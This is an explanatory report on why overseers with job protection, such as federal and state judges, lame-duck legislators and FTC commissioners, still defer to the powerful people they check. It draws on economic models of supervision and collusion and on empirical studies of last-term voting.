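# Why insulated overseers still defer to the powerful people they oversee

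## What insulation is meant to do, and how to tell deference from agreement

An overseer is a person or body that checks someone else's decisions and objects to the wrong ones. Judges check governments, company directors check chief executives, and auditors check the accounts of the firms that hire them. Some AI companies have set up committees and trusts to do similar work. The people under review are often powerful enough to punish anyone who objects, so many institutions protect their overseers. Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, some officials can lose their posts only for causes listed in a statute, and some trustees cannot hold a financial stake in the company they watch. Whether overseers use that protection to defy powerful people varies by type of institution.

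Insulation means formal protection against career consequences. The principal is the powerful person or group whose decisions the overseer checks, such as a chief executive, a president or a party leader. The beneficiaries are the people the overseer acts for, such as voters, shareholders or the public. Deference means going along with the principal against one's own judgment or duty. An overseer who examines a plan, thinks it is right and approves it is not deferring.

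Economists usually call the beneficiary "the principal", because the beneficiary hands a task to somebody else and hopes for faithful work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Jean Tirole, 1985) describes a chain of principal, supervisor and agent, who correspond to this report's beneficiary, overseer and principal. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) instead calls the overseer the "principal" and the person overseen the "agent".

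### The case for insulation

An overseer whom nobody can dismiss, underpay or vote out has no career reason to stay silent. Alexander Hamilton made this argument for judges in 1788, in *Federalist No. 79*, which Ballotpedia reproduces: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He wanted judges to have fixed salaries, which he thought would support their independence more than anything except permanent office. In *Federalist No. 78*, reprinted in *The Complete Federalist Papers and Anti-Federalist Papers*, he had already defended permanent office as the best source of judicial firmness.

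Tirole's model contains a formal version of the same idea. An engineer samples the pieces that a worker makes, counts the faulty ones and reports to the owner, who cannot judge quality directly. If the engineer and the worker have no way to trade favours, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. Life tenure and protected pay work the same way for a judge. But Tirole assumes that the engineer does the sampling, and a fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to do it carefully.

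US law later extended protection to regulators. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. It gave commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Franklin Roosevelt nevertheless dismissed one of them, William Humphrey, in 1933, writing that their minds did not "go along together" on policy. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In Teaching American History's text of the decision, the Court reasons, much as Hamilton did, that nobody can rely on officials to resist a person who can fire them at will. The Court also noted a limit that Congress had accepted from the start, that the commission would be independent of the president "except in its selection".

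In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. This objection applies even where insulation works, since an official whom nobody can remove may also ignore the beneficiaries. The majority also claimed that freeing officials from presidential control often only makes them more subservient to Congress. If that is right, an overseer protected from one powerful body may defer to another.

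### When an overseer speaks up

A simple decision rule helps to separate the things that insulation changes from the things it leaves alone. The rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An overseer who has noticed a problem objects if

w × v > c + k

Here w is the chance that objecting changes the outcome, and v is how much the overseer cares about that outcome. The career harm from objecting, such as dismissal, lost pay or electoral defeat, is c. All other harm from objecting is k, including lost friendships, lost access to the principal, lower standing among colleagues and threats to personal safety. Insulation sets c to zero but leaves w, v and k unchanged.

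Suppose that v is 10, k is 4, and c is 3 for an overseer without protection.

| Chance that objecting works (w) | Career cost (c) | w × v | c + k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Stays silent |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Stays silent |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Stays silent |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Objects |

In this example, protection makes a difference only when w is between 0.4 and 0.7. Below 0.4, the overseer stays quiet even with protection, because they think speaking up is too likely to fail to justify the other costs. Above 0.7, the overseer would have spoken up without protection. In general, insulation changes the decision only when w × v is greater than k but no greater than c + k.

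The overseer also has to notice the problem first. If a fully protected overseer has a 0.3 chance of noticing a problem, always objects when they notice it, and has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, they will stop the problem 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). Doubling the chance of noticing would double the success rate to 30%.

The terms that the rule treats as separate are connected in practice. A principal who shuts out a critic harms that critic now, which counts toward k, and also makes it harder for them to notice the next problem.

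### Costs that tenure does not remove

In Tirole's example of the engineer, the value of supervision can depend heavily on k. Suppose the engineer and the worker can trade favours that the owner cannot see. Their best course is to under-report faults and share the gain. If the owner can observe only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner does better to hire no engineer. Tirole points out that this result is extreme. An owner who has some independent measure of quality can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the value of supervision.

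The favours are seldom cash, because a payment is evidence of collusion. Workers can refrain from strikes and from complaints about a foreman. Defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, and take the blame for officials' failures. Tirole also lists mutual affection and respect. Such favours are hard to police because most have an innocent explanation. A contractor can always say that the former official was the most talented candidate. Although a later job is a career matter, security in the present post does not protect an overseer from losing that later job, so it belongs in k in the decision rule.

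Tirole supports this account with other scholars' studies and with what he calls "casual empiricism". The sociologist Michel Crozier, for example, found that foremen in French public organisations mostly sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own workshops. Such examples show that collusion happens but don't measure how common it is.

Tirole's argument also suggests a drawback to the permanent office Hamilton favoured. People can trade unwritten favours more easily when they expect to deal with each other for years. Permanent office lets overseers object without risking their careers, but it also gives the overseer and the principal time to become useful to each other. Tirole therefore saw value in short relationships. He cited consulting firms and the elite corps of French civil servants, whose independence he attributed to secure jobs and pay combined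 with frequent moves between organisations. A long relationship with the beneficiary can discourage such exchanges. For example, a professor who recommends every student too warmly will lose credibility with the profession. But the principal is better placed to reward loyalty, because the principal usually knows what the overseer saw and the beneficiary often does not.

### Why an uninformed overseer approves

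In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody can punish the overseer, but the overseer still approves proposals that a better-informed person would reject. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, and an overseer can have the first without the second.

The principal (the model's "agent") looks for a project to carry out, and several candidates look identical at the start. The principal learns what each one would yield with probability e, and the overseer does with probability E. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but the effort counts against their payoff. To the overseer, their own favourite project is worth B and the principal's favourite is worth αB on average. The number α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests match. Doing nothing is worth zero,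 and some candidates are bad enough that neither party wants to pick one blindly.

If the overseer is informed, the overseer picks the best project and overrules the principal where they differ. If only the principal is informed, the principal proposes the project that suits the principal. The overseer cannot tell whether it is the best one, but it is worth αB on average, which is more than zero, and choosing another at random could be disastrous. So the overseer approves. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The overseer's expected payoff is therefore

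E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of investigating. The overseer keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B. That quantity shrinks as e and α rise, which means that an overseer looks less closely at a principal who comes well prepared and seems to want the same things.

Suppose the principal is always informed, the overseer is informed 30% of the time, and the two favour the same project 60% of the time. Out of 100 proposals, a fully informed overseer would reject 40. This overseer rejects 12 of those and approves the other 28 without knowing there is reason to reject them. These 28 approvals count as deference if the overseer had a duty to find out, even though each was sensible given what the overseer knew.

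The result depends on the basic model's assumption that even the principal's favourite project does the overseer no harm, which may not hold when the stakes are high. Aghion and Tirole note that if a proposal might be harmful, an uninformed overseer can refuse to approve anything until the principal provides evidence that rules the harm out. This gives formal authority some force even without independent knowledge, but only if the overseer can verify the evidence rather than take the principal's word for it.

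Several ordinary conditions make blind approval more likely. An overseer with too many matters to review learns less about each. Urgency has a similar effect, because investigating delays the project, so the overseer makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. Adding more overseers may not help, since each can leave the work to the others, although it does help if the effort becomes very burdensome for any one person.

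An overseer's power to overrule can discourage the principal from sharing information. If the principal knows something that would make the overseer's investigation easier, sharing it raises the chance that the overseer will learn enough to say no. In the model, a principal whose interests are far from the overseer's does better to keep quiet, while one whose interests are close gains by sharing, so an overseer with a veto may hear least from the principals who most need checking. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI tools that advise managers, extends the point about real authority to software. It warns that control can pass to a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off.

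### Reading silence

If a board has approved every proposal from its chief executive for ten years, the directors may have deferred, agreed each time, or failed to notice what was wrong. Or the chief executive may have dropped or changed the proposals they would have refused, in which case the board was effective even though the minutes don't show it. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn that counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate leaves out the projects the subordinate never put forward.

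Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1982) faced this problem in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, when they studied Congress's oversight of the FTC. The number of hearings Congress held on regulatory agencies could not show whether the agencies ran themselves. Many observers took the small number as proof that they did, but Weingast and Moran replied that hearings would also be rare if agencies already did what Congress wanted, because there would be little to punish.

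So Weingast and Moran looked at whether the FTC's work changed with its overseers' preferences, which they measured using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, gave to senators. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law, the Truth-in-Lending Act, when members of its Senate subcommittee had higher ratings. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee's membership turned over almost completely, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. Public hearings and sanctions followed in 1979. Weingast and Moran interpreted these as new overseers reversing a policy that the old ones had encouraged.

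This is better evidence than a count of hearings, though a change in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the commissioners. It also lends some support to the majority's claim in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the FTC's commissioners were protected from removal by the president throughout those years and their caseload followed the wishes of a Senate subcommittee.

Two comparisons help tell deference from agreement. One follows the same person before and after protection begins, such as a legislator who has decided not to run again. The person's convictions probably change little over a few months, so a sudden rise in objections suggests that career worries had been holding them back. The timing of the rise matters, because growing older and facing different proposals can also change how often a person objects. If the person behaves as before, the result is harder to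 interpret. They may have agreed all along, or friendship, low odds of success or ignorance may have kept them from objecting.

The other comparison is between overseers the principal chose and overseers someone else chose, ideally on the same body and voting on the same proposals, so that both groups face the same agenda, including any gaps left by proposals the principal withdrew. If those the principal chose object less often, selection matters. They may feel they owe the principal something, or the principal may have picked people who already agreed. Those who already agreed are not deferring, and job security would not make them object.

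## Legislators who will not face the voters again

Members of the US Congress keep their seats for about two months after a November election, even if they lost it or did not run. A meeting of either chamber during those weeks is called a lame-duck session, and the departing members, or lame ducks, can still vote. Some states have term limits, so their legislators can spend a whole final term with no re-election to win. A change in behaviour at this stage is called a last-term effect. It could occur in anyone whose term is ending, including judges and company directors, but legislators leave an unusually full record of their votes.

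Legislators differ from most insulated overseers because the voters who can dismiss them are also the people their oversight is meant to benefit. Retirement therefore frees a legislator from the public, whereas life tenure protects a judge from politicians. Presidents and party leaders also lose some power over a retiring legislator, because they can no longer threaten to back a rival for the party's nomination.

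Departing members might therefore drift away from their voters, defy their party's leaders, or both. Researchers often call all of this "shirking". But a Democrat from an evenly divided district who loses and then starts voting like a firm liberal has moved away from the district's voters in a way that may please the Democratic leadership. To find out whether career worries had been producing deference to leaders, we need to know whether departing members defy them.

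### Narrow losers and narrow winners

Retirement is a choice, and members who retire may differ from those who stay in ways that also affect their votes. *Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing members who narrowly lost re-election with those who narrowly won. Luck plays a large part in such close results, so the two groups should be much alike. After the election, both return to the House and vote on the same bills, but only the winners will face the voters again as sitting members.

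He examined six lame-duck sessions between 2010 and 2020. His data covered 1,954 members who had run for re-election against a serious opponent from the other party, including 128 who lost. He measured how each member's voting changed after the election, and compared losers only with winners from the same party in the same Congress. His main estimate rests on 81 losers and 141 winners whose margins were below 7.4 percentage points. The voting of losers and winners had not been diverging in the year before the election.

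Schönenberger measured voting with W-NOMINATE, a statistical procedure that places legislators on a line so that those who vote alike are close together. Scores run from -1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The procedure omits nearly unanimous votes because they reveal little about differences between members. A score gives a member's position relative to colleagues and does not measure whether the member obeyed party leaders.

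After the election, narrow losers moved 0.1 further towards their own party's extreme than narrow winners did, with Democrats becoming more liberal and Republicans more conservative. That is 5% of the scale, or about the average distance between a House member and the middle of their own party in 2019–2021. By Schönenberger's rough calculation, replacing the member with an opponent from the other party would change the seat's voting about six times as much.

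He concluded that the need to win votes had been holding these members closer to the centre. The shift was about 0.16 for members whose past results pointed to a very close race, and he could not distinguish it from zero for members who had looked safe. If anger at losing had caused the shift, it should have been strongest among members who had expected to win easily.

Losing also made members 4.5 percentage points more likely to miss a vote. If they turned up only for issues they felt strongly about, their records could look more extreme even if their positions hadn't changed. But Schönenberger found almost the same shift after adjusting for absence.

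Schönenberger's test of party loyalty is the most relevant to deference. Party leaders in Congress can reward loyal members with committee seats, floor time and campaign money, and withhold these from rebels, but a member who is about to leave has little use for any of them. Schönenberger therefore measured how often each member voted the same way as their party's whip, a senior member who presses colleagues to vote the party line. Although defeated members moved away from their voters, he detected no change in their loyalty to the party. The share of votes that narrow losers cast with their whip fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to narrow winners, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

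Both findings can be true, because a member can move towards the party's extreme by siding less often with the other party and more often with rebels on their own flank, while still agreeing with the whip just as often overall.

The loyalty result has limits. The standard error leaves room for a fall of about 6 points. Members voted with their whip about 91% of the time after the election, so a rise in dissent from 9% to 15% of votes could have gone undetected. A member might also defer only on one or two important votes, which would hardly affect an average over a session. Schönenberger also points out that members from competitive districts may be less open to party pressure to begin with. Members from safe seats, who have more to fear from their own party's primary voters than from the other party, mostly fall outside his comparison and may have more unexpressed disagreement.

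### Evidence from term limits and retirements

Schönenberger contrasts his result with research on state legislators who had reached their term limits, which found less effort in the final term but no ideological shift. That research covered about 6,200 legislators, more than 780,000 bills and over 16 million votes. The researchers compared each legislator's final term with their earlier terms, then compared that change with the changes among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run again.

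Legislators in their final term missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with 10% otherwise. They sponsored about 1.6 fewer bills, against an average of 27, and their committee work fell by about 8%. The drop in overall effort was larger in states with lifetime bans than in states where a legislator could run again after sitting out a term, as we would expect if the hope of re-election motivated the work. Yet their positions hardly changed. Interest groups rate legislators on issues such as abortion, guns and taxes, and most of the estimated changes in these ratings were below one point on a 100-point scale. The method can only detect a general movement, though, so if some Republicans moved left and others moved right, the changes would cancel out.

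Selection may explain part of the difference from Schönenberger's finding. A legislator must win several elections before reaching a term limit, and by then voters may have removed anyone whose views were far from theirs. Those who remain can vote as they please without drifting. Term limits also make a political career less valuable, which may attract candidates who care more about their convictions than about staying in office, and who would therefore have less hidden disagreement to reveal.

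Public attention may matter too. Congressional races get far more news coverage, and a House member in a close race has good reason to worry about each controversial vote. Few voters know how their state legislator votes, so state legislators may never have moved towards the centre to please them. Schönenberger accepts that both results may be right in their own settings. His applies to competitive House seats, and he leaves open whether it extends to term-limited legislators.

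Most earlier research on Congress found that members vote much the same way after announcing retirement. This could be because their convictions are stable, or because voters chose members who already agreed with them. Comparing votes before and after the announcement may also understate any change, because members usually decide to leave before they announce it and may start voting differently then.

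The older evidence on party loyalty is contradictory. Schönenberger cites research in which retiring House members voted with their party more often than returning members between 1983 and 1995, and other research in which retiring members did so less often between 1975 and 1983.

In *How Lame Are Lame Ducks?*, Koopman, Mitchell and Hamilton (2016) examined more than 51,000 House and Senate votes from 1939 to 2014 and found slightly less party voting in lame-duck sessions than in regular ones. Party unity was about 3 percentage points lower for both parties in the House and about 2 points lower for Senate Democrats, but it did not fall among Senate Republicans. The share of House members missing a vote was 4.2 points higher in lame-duck sessions.

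But these figures describe whole chambers, and most members in a lame-duck session have just won re-election. Koopman and colleagues report that about 6% of House members typically lose and about 5% retire. If that 11% caused the whole 3-point drop in unity, they would have to vote with the party about 27 points less often on average. Schönenberger's estimate for narrow losers was under 1 point. Returning members must therefore account for much of the change, perhaps because the next election is two years away or because the bills are different. Koopman and colleagues adjusted for the time of year, since Congress tends to leave its most contentious bills until the end, but this may not capture every difference between sessions.

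Retiring members seem to speak more freely. In *When members of Congress announce their retirement, this is how they change*, Romano (2017) compared the floor speeches of 103 House members before and after they announced their retirement between 1997 and 2007. After the announcement, they acknowledged several points of view more often and expressed certainty less often. The change was greatest in the first few months and then faded. Romano was writing after two Republican senators, Bob Corker and Jeff Flake, had denounced President Donald Trump and announced that they would not run again, and he advised readers not to expect the senators' votes to change much. Speeches by departing members may inform voters, but a president whom they criticise can still win every vote in Congress.

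### The next job

Departing legislators usually need work, and the people they are supposed to check may be able to provide it. Defying those people can therefore still hurt a legislator's job prospects, and that harm is part of k in the decision rule.

Senator George Norris warned in the 1920s that defeated members of Congress would sell their votes to the president for appointments. A lame-duck session then followed every congressional election and could last until March. Norris campaigned for the Twentieth Amendment, which in 1933 shortened the period between election and departure. His worry was reasonable, because lobbying firms offered few jobs to former members in those days, which made a government post attractive.

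President Warren Harding's attempt to subsidise merchant shipping in 1922 shows how the exchange could work. Albert Lasker, the head of the government's Shipping Board, lobbied Republican members for the bill. According to a history cited in *Legislative Shirking in the Pre-Twentieth Amendment Era* (Jenkins and Nokken, 2008), Lasker reportedly told them that Harding would withhold appointments from opponents. He also kept a list of Republicans who had asked for favours and how they had voted. Koopman and colleagues report that defeated Republicans overwhelmingly supported the unpopular bill and later received a disproportionate share of jobs in the administration.

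Jenkins and Nokken tested whether such deals were common between 1877 and 1933. Of 273 executive appointments in their data, 182 went to lame ducks from the president's party. The president's party often loses seats at midterm elections, so part of that two-thirds share may reflect who was looking for work. Jenkins and Nokken found little systematic evidence that departing members changed their voting, and concluded that presidential influence over lame-duck sessions had not been a major problem.

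That conclusion does not settle whether jobs kept members loyal. A member who once supported the president to win re-election might now support him to get a post, with no change in how the member votes. Stable convictions would also leave votes unchanged, so the voting record fits both explanations.

Members who leave the House to run for statewide office, such as governor or senator, offer a clearer test because their next goal is known. These members did change their votes between the two sessions of their last House term, partly by moving towards their state party's delegation in Congress. They needed a nomination, campaign help and votes from across the state, so some of the movement may have been an effort to please a new electorate. Even so, its direction fits the idea that a party can reward loyal service after a member leaves, much as a pension does. The prospect of such a reward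 cannot restrain a member who wants nothing more from the party, which limits its use under compulsory term limits.

Dabros argues in *Horizon problems in Congress?* that prospective employers restrain departing members more broadly. Employers dislike opportunism, so a member who wants a good job has reason to keep turning up and working. He found support for this in several kinds of behaviour, including absences, foreign travel and bill sponsorship. This restraint can serve the public when it discourages laziness, but it is less helpful if the employer depends on the party's leaders and does not want to hire somebody those leaders dislike.

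Some outside pressures weaken when a career in Congress ends. In the 1982 lame-duck session, the House voted on a bill to protect American carmakers from imports. Koopman and colleagues cite research showing that 66% of departing members opposed it, while 57% of returning members supported it. They also cite a study of the 2008 vote to rescue car manufacturers, which found that the industry's campaign contributions were associated with the votes of returning members but not with those of retiring members. A donor has less influence over someone who is no longer raising money, though a company that donates may still have influence as a possible employer.

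### The 2021 impeachment trial

In January 2021 the House impeached Trump for inciting the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The Senate voted on February 13, after he had left office. Conviction required 67 votes and received 57, including seven of the 50 Republicans. Four Republican senators had announced by then that they would not run again.

| Senator | Announced retirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
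| Richard Burr | July 2016 | Guilty |
| Pat Toomey | October 5, 2020 | Guilty |
| Rob Portman | January 25, 2021 | Not guilty |
| Richard Shelby | February 8, 2021 | Not guilty |

Two of the four retiring Republicans voted to convict, compared with five of the other 46, or 11%. That gap depends on only two people. If the seven guilty votes had been distributed at random among the 50 Republicans, at least two of these four senators would have voted guilty about 9% of the time. Roy Blunt, who voted not guilty, announced his retirement on March 8. If he had already decided to retire by the February vote, the figure for retiring senators would be two out of five.

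The vote also does not show which senators acquitted out of deference and which thought acquittal was right. Many Republicans argued that the Senate had no power to try a former president, and some of them surely believed it. Five of the Republicans who voted to convict had not announced their retirement. Three of them, Bill Cassidy, Susan Collins and Ben Sasse, had won new six-year terms three months earlier, and their distance from the next election may have given them some of the freedom that retirement gave Burr and Toomey. Lisa Murkowski, however, voted to convict with an election due the following year.

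Some Republicans described fears for their own or their families' safety that had nothing to do with their careers. Senator Mitt Romney, who voted to convict, told his biographer McKay Coppins about a conversation among Republican senators during the trial. When one senator leaned towards conviction, colleagues urged him to think of his own safety and his children, and he voted to acquit. Romney also recalled a House member who had wanted to impeach Trump but feared for his family. Romney was paying about $5,000 a day for private security.

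Representative Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican who had voted to impeach, gave a more direct account when he announced in September 2021 that he would not run again. He told *The New York Times* that he had needed a police escort when he arrived at Cleveland's airport with his wife and children. Threats to his family contributed to his decision.

Romney's stories about unnamed colleagues are second-hand, and a frightened senator might also have had political reasons to acquit. But the stories describe a danger that retirement does not remove, since someone angry about an impeachment vote can threaten a departing member as easily as one who is staying. The danger may lessen over time as attention moves elsewhere, but leaving does not protect the member's family at the time of the vote.

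In the decision rule, retirement put c close to zero for these senators, but k may have been very high. One vote was also unlikely to change the outcome, since the total fell ten votes short of conviction. A retiring senator who believed Trump guilty could therefore expect that voting to convict would carry a real risk at home and have almost no effect on the verdict.

### Republicans leaving in 2025 and 2026

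The Congress elected in 2024 has a larger group of departing members. *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (ABC News, 2026) gives the total as of December 4, 2026. *How "wave babies" took over Congress* (Radcliffe and Marriner, 2026) reports that a record number of House members left by choice, more of them Republicans than Democrats. Before the November election, 37 Republican-held House seats were open because the member was retiring or seeking another office, and four Republican incumbents had lost primaries, according to The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027) House Seats by State*. Democrats then won control of both chambers, and the Republicans they defeated joined the departing members.

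If fear for their careers had been the main thing keeping legislators from dissenting, the lame-duck session that followed should have been difficult for Trump. An early test came on November 10, when Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, forced a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, alleging that he had defied Congress and illegally continued a war in Iran. Republican leaders had prepared for a rebellion. But Santaliz (2026) reports in *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort* that the House voted 211 to 204 to send the measure back to committee, and Massie was the only Republican to vote against this.

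That leaves dozens of departing Republicans who either supported their leaders or did not vote. Some may have deliberately skipped the vote. Others may have agreed with Vice President JD Vance's argument that impeachment was the wrong way to settle a policy disagreement. A single vote on a drastic measure cannot show how many were deferring, but it does show that leaving office did not lead to a general revolt.

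Massie is also weak evidence for a last-term effect. He had lost his primary in May to a candidate closer to Trump, but he had defied the president well before that, notably by leading the 2025 effort to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Leaving Congress cannot explain that earlier dissent, which helped to end his career there.

Two senators also opposed Trump before announcing that they would leave. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, whom *Congress Is Headed for a Massive Turnover* (de Guzman and Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes as a critic of Trump within the party, voted against advancing Trump's main tax and spending bill on June 28, 2025. Trump threatened to support a primary challenger. Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again, and he also voted against the bill on final passage. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky voted against three of Trump's most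 controversial nominees, including Hegseth, in January and February 2025. He announced his retirement on February 20, then voted for the tax bill in July. McConnell was 83 and had already given up the party leadership, so he may have decided to leave long before he announced it. In that case, comparing his votes before and after the announcement would miss a last-term effect, a problem that also affected the older studies of retirement.

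Absences were more visible than open defiance. Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, reports that nine Republicans missed every House vote in the week of November 16, and that leaders cancelled a planned procedural vote after 14 failed to appear. Some of them may have been returning members, but the pattern resembles the extra absences that Schönenberger found. Absences can obstruct leaders with a narrow majority, but they give the public no clear objection to consider. Departing members also had a reason to cooperate. In Walker (2026), *Republicans' final weeks in power may be consumed by fights*, the Democratic strategist Rodell Mollineau pointed out that if those members later sought lobbying work or ran for office again, former colleagues would remember who had turned up.

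By early December, resistance to Trump had spread well beyond the members who were leaving. Political Wire's *Republicans Ramp Up Resistance to Trump* (2026) quotes a report in *The Hill* that Republican lawmakers were pushing back harder over the Iran war, some of his nominees and a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. The report attributed the change to the party's "disastrous" midterm results. Returning members still had careers to protect, but after those losses they may have judged that staying close to Trump was more likely to hurt them with voters than resisting him.

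## Judges with life tenure or a final term

US federal judges have life tenure and protected pay, about as much career protection as any overseer could want. Once their pensions vest, they receive a full salary whether or not they keep working, according to *The Law and Policy of Judicial Retirement*.

Judges are also well placed to object. Both sides of a lawsuit bring them evidence and arguments, so they rely less on the principal for information than company directors do. One ruling can halt a government policy, whereas a single senator's vote rarely changes an outcome. In the decision rule, c is close to zero and w is often high. Judges' votes are also public, usually with written reasons. If judges still favour the government against their own view of the law, the cause must be something that secure tenure does not remove.

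Epstein and Posner (2016), in *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President*, calculated that presidents won about 65% of the votes that justices cast between 1937 and 2014 in cases involving the federal government. This does not show that justices defer to the president, because government lawyers can settle a weak case or decline to appeal it, so they may win often because they choose their cases well. A better test is whether judges vote differently when their own prospects change or when a different president takes office.

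### State judges in their final term

About nine in ten US state judges face the voters at some point, and some others need a governor or legislature to reappoint them. Roughly two-thirds of states bar judges from seeking another term after a certain age, usually about 70. Judges who will reach that age before their term ends know they are serving their last term.

*The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (Shepherd, 2009) examined state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. Judges who needed Republicans to keep them in office tended to rule in line with Republican policy, and those who needed Democrats tended to rule more liberally. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) reported that judges who faced Republican voters in partisan elections sided more often with businesses against individuals, with employers in labour disputes and with hospitals in malpractice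 cases. Pressure could explain this, but Republican voters may also choose judges who are already conservative.

In the second article she studied pressure from politicians by measuring how often judges sided with the government in civil cases. Her data covered more than 28,000 decisions and 470 judges. Her comparison group was judges who face only an unopposed yes-or-no vote, which about 99% of them survive. She adjusted for each judge's estimated ideology and time on the court, the type of case and the politics of the state. The table gives her results for cases involving the executive branch, in percentage points above the comparison group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences at the 5% level.

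| Who decides whether the judge stays | All judges | Judges in their last term before compulsory retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 7* | 5 |
| Legislature | 8* | 12* |
| Voters in partisan elections | 6* | 0.5 |
| Voters in nonpartisan elections | 3 | 3 |

Judges who depended on a governor for reappointment favoured the government by an estimated 7 points before their last term and 5 points during it. The last-term estimate is based on about a tenth as many votes, too few to show whether the tendency disappeared or stayed at 7 points. Shepherd concluded that worries about reappointment were the main influence on these judges, because the last-term estimate was not statistically significant. Judges who had depended on a legislature still favoured the government in their last term, which she attributed partly to political loyalty.

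The timing of votes supports her conclusion better. Judges who needed a governor's approval became about 1.6 percentage points more likely to side with the government with each year closer to the governor's decision. Gratitude for the original appointment would be strongest at the start of a term, so it should have produced the opposite trend. In California and New Hampshire, where governors appointed judges but did not decide whether to keep them, judges sided with the executive branch less often than the comparison group did, though two states are a small sample.

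Judges who run for re-election also need money, and their donors may have an interest in the cases they decide. *Free to Judge Revisited* (Kang and Shepherd, 2026) followed 31 elected state supreme court justices through their last two terms. The justices favoured their contributors' interests significantly less once they could not run again. Kang and Shepherd had earlier compared different judges across all fifty states and found that the link between donations and votes was one-half to two-thirds weaker among those in their final term.

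Donors may give money to candidates who already agree with them, or judges may rule with the next campaign in mind. A final term removes only the second influence, because it does not change how the judge won the seat, so the drop suggests that re-election worries had been biasing these judges. The remaining third to half of the link between donations and rulings may reflect agreement, gratitude or habit. This is clearer evidence of a last-term effect than the research on term-limited state legislators, whose positions hardly changed.

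Ordinary voters also put pressure on judges. LSE's *State supreme court justices are more likely to reverse death penalty sentences* (2014) describes research finding that justices with insecure seats tended to make popular decisions on the death penalty while they still faced re-election, but were more likely to cast unpopular votes in their final terms. Insulation in these cases protected defendants from public opinion, which is different from protecting the public against powerful people.

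### Gratitude to the appointing president

A federal judge never needs reappointment but owes the post to a particular president. Epstein and Posner quote Charles Pinckney, a framer of the US Constitution, who thought that judges could never forget "from whom they have received their present elevation". Even with life tenure, a judge may feel indebted to the president without expecting anything more from them.

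To test for it, they compared how often each Supreme Court justice sided with the government under the president who appointed them and under other presidents, using 29,264 votes. Justices sided with the government 66% of the time when the president who appointed them was in office and 60% of the time otherwise. After adjustments, including one for the ideological distance between justice and president, the figures were 66% and 61%.

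Party loyalty could produce the same gap, so the study also compared justices' support for the president who appointed them with their support for only those later presidents who were of the same party. Stephen Breyer, for instance, was appointed by Bill Clinton and later served under Barack Obama, another Democrat. Democratic appointees supported their own president's government 67% of the time and that of other Democrats 59% of the time. The figures for Republican appointees were 64% and 63%, a difference small enough to be chance.

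Shared ideology may still explain some of the Democratic gap. Presidents choose people who agree with them about the disputes of the day, and those disputes change. Franklin Roosevelt's appointees voted for his government 68% of the time, compared with 57% for later Democratic presidents, but they were also committed supporters of his New Deal programme. Epstein and Posner measured each justice's ideology as a career average on a single left-right scale, which can miss close agreement on one issue or a gradual change of mind over decades. Because the appointing president always comes first, their comparison is also partly between a justice's early and later years.

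Some presidents also bring stronger cases. Clinton's two appointees supported his government 66% of the time and Obama's supported his 48% of the time, but support among all the justices was also about 11 points lower under Obama. The study adjusted for whether the government had brought the appeal and for the president's popularity, but not for the quality of each administration's legal arguments.

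Personal ties do not seem to explain the pattern either. Justices who had been the president's friends or had worked for him were no more loyal than other justices, though there were few of them. Tom Clark, a friend of Harry Truman, voted for Truman's government 64% of the time and for the governments of John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson 76% of the time. He voted against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

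Even if gratitude caused the whole adjusted gap, it would change only about five votes in every hundred. That could decide a close case, but judges could still often rule against the president who appointed them. In 1974, three of Richard Nixon's appointees joined the unanimous decision ordering him to hand over the White House tapes. The data end in 2014, before Donald Trump appointed any judges. In November 2020, Judge Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee to a federal appeals court, wrote the opinion rejecting the Trump campaign's challenge to the Pennsylvania election result.

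### Hope of promotion

A president can offer little more to most Supreme Court justices, but judges on the circuit courts, the federal appeals courts directly below, may still hope for promotion to the Supreme Court. The risk of missing that promotion belongs in k, as does a departing legislator's risk of losing a later job.

*Courting the President* (Black and Owens 2016) compares how the circuit judges most likely to be promoted ruled when the Supreme Court had a vacancy and when it did not. During vacancies, these judges voted more often in line with the president's preferences and ruled more often for the federal government. The study also tracked judges with little chance of promotion over the same periods, which helps separate the effect of ambition from anything that affected all judges.

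This is better evidence of deference than the gap among Supreme Court justices, because a judge's convictions are unlikely to change just when a seat opens. Black and Owens, in *Legal scholarship highlight*, attribute the change to the vacancies.

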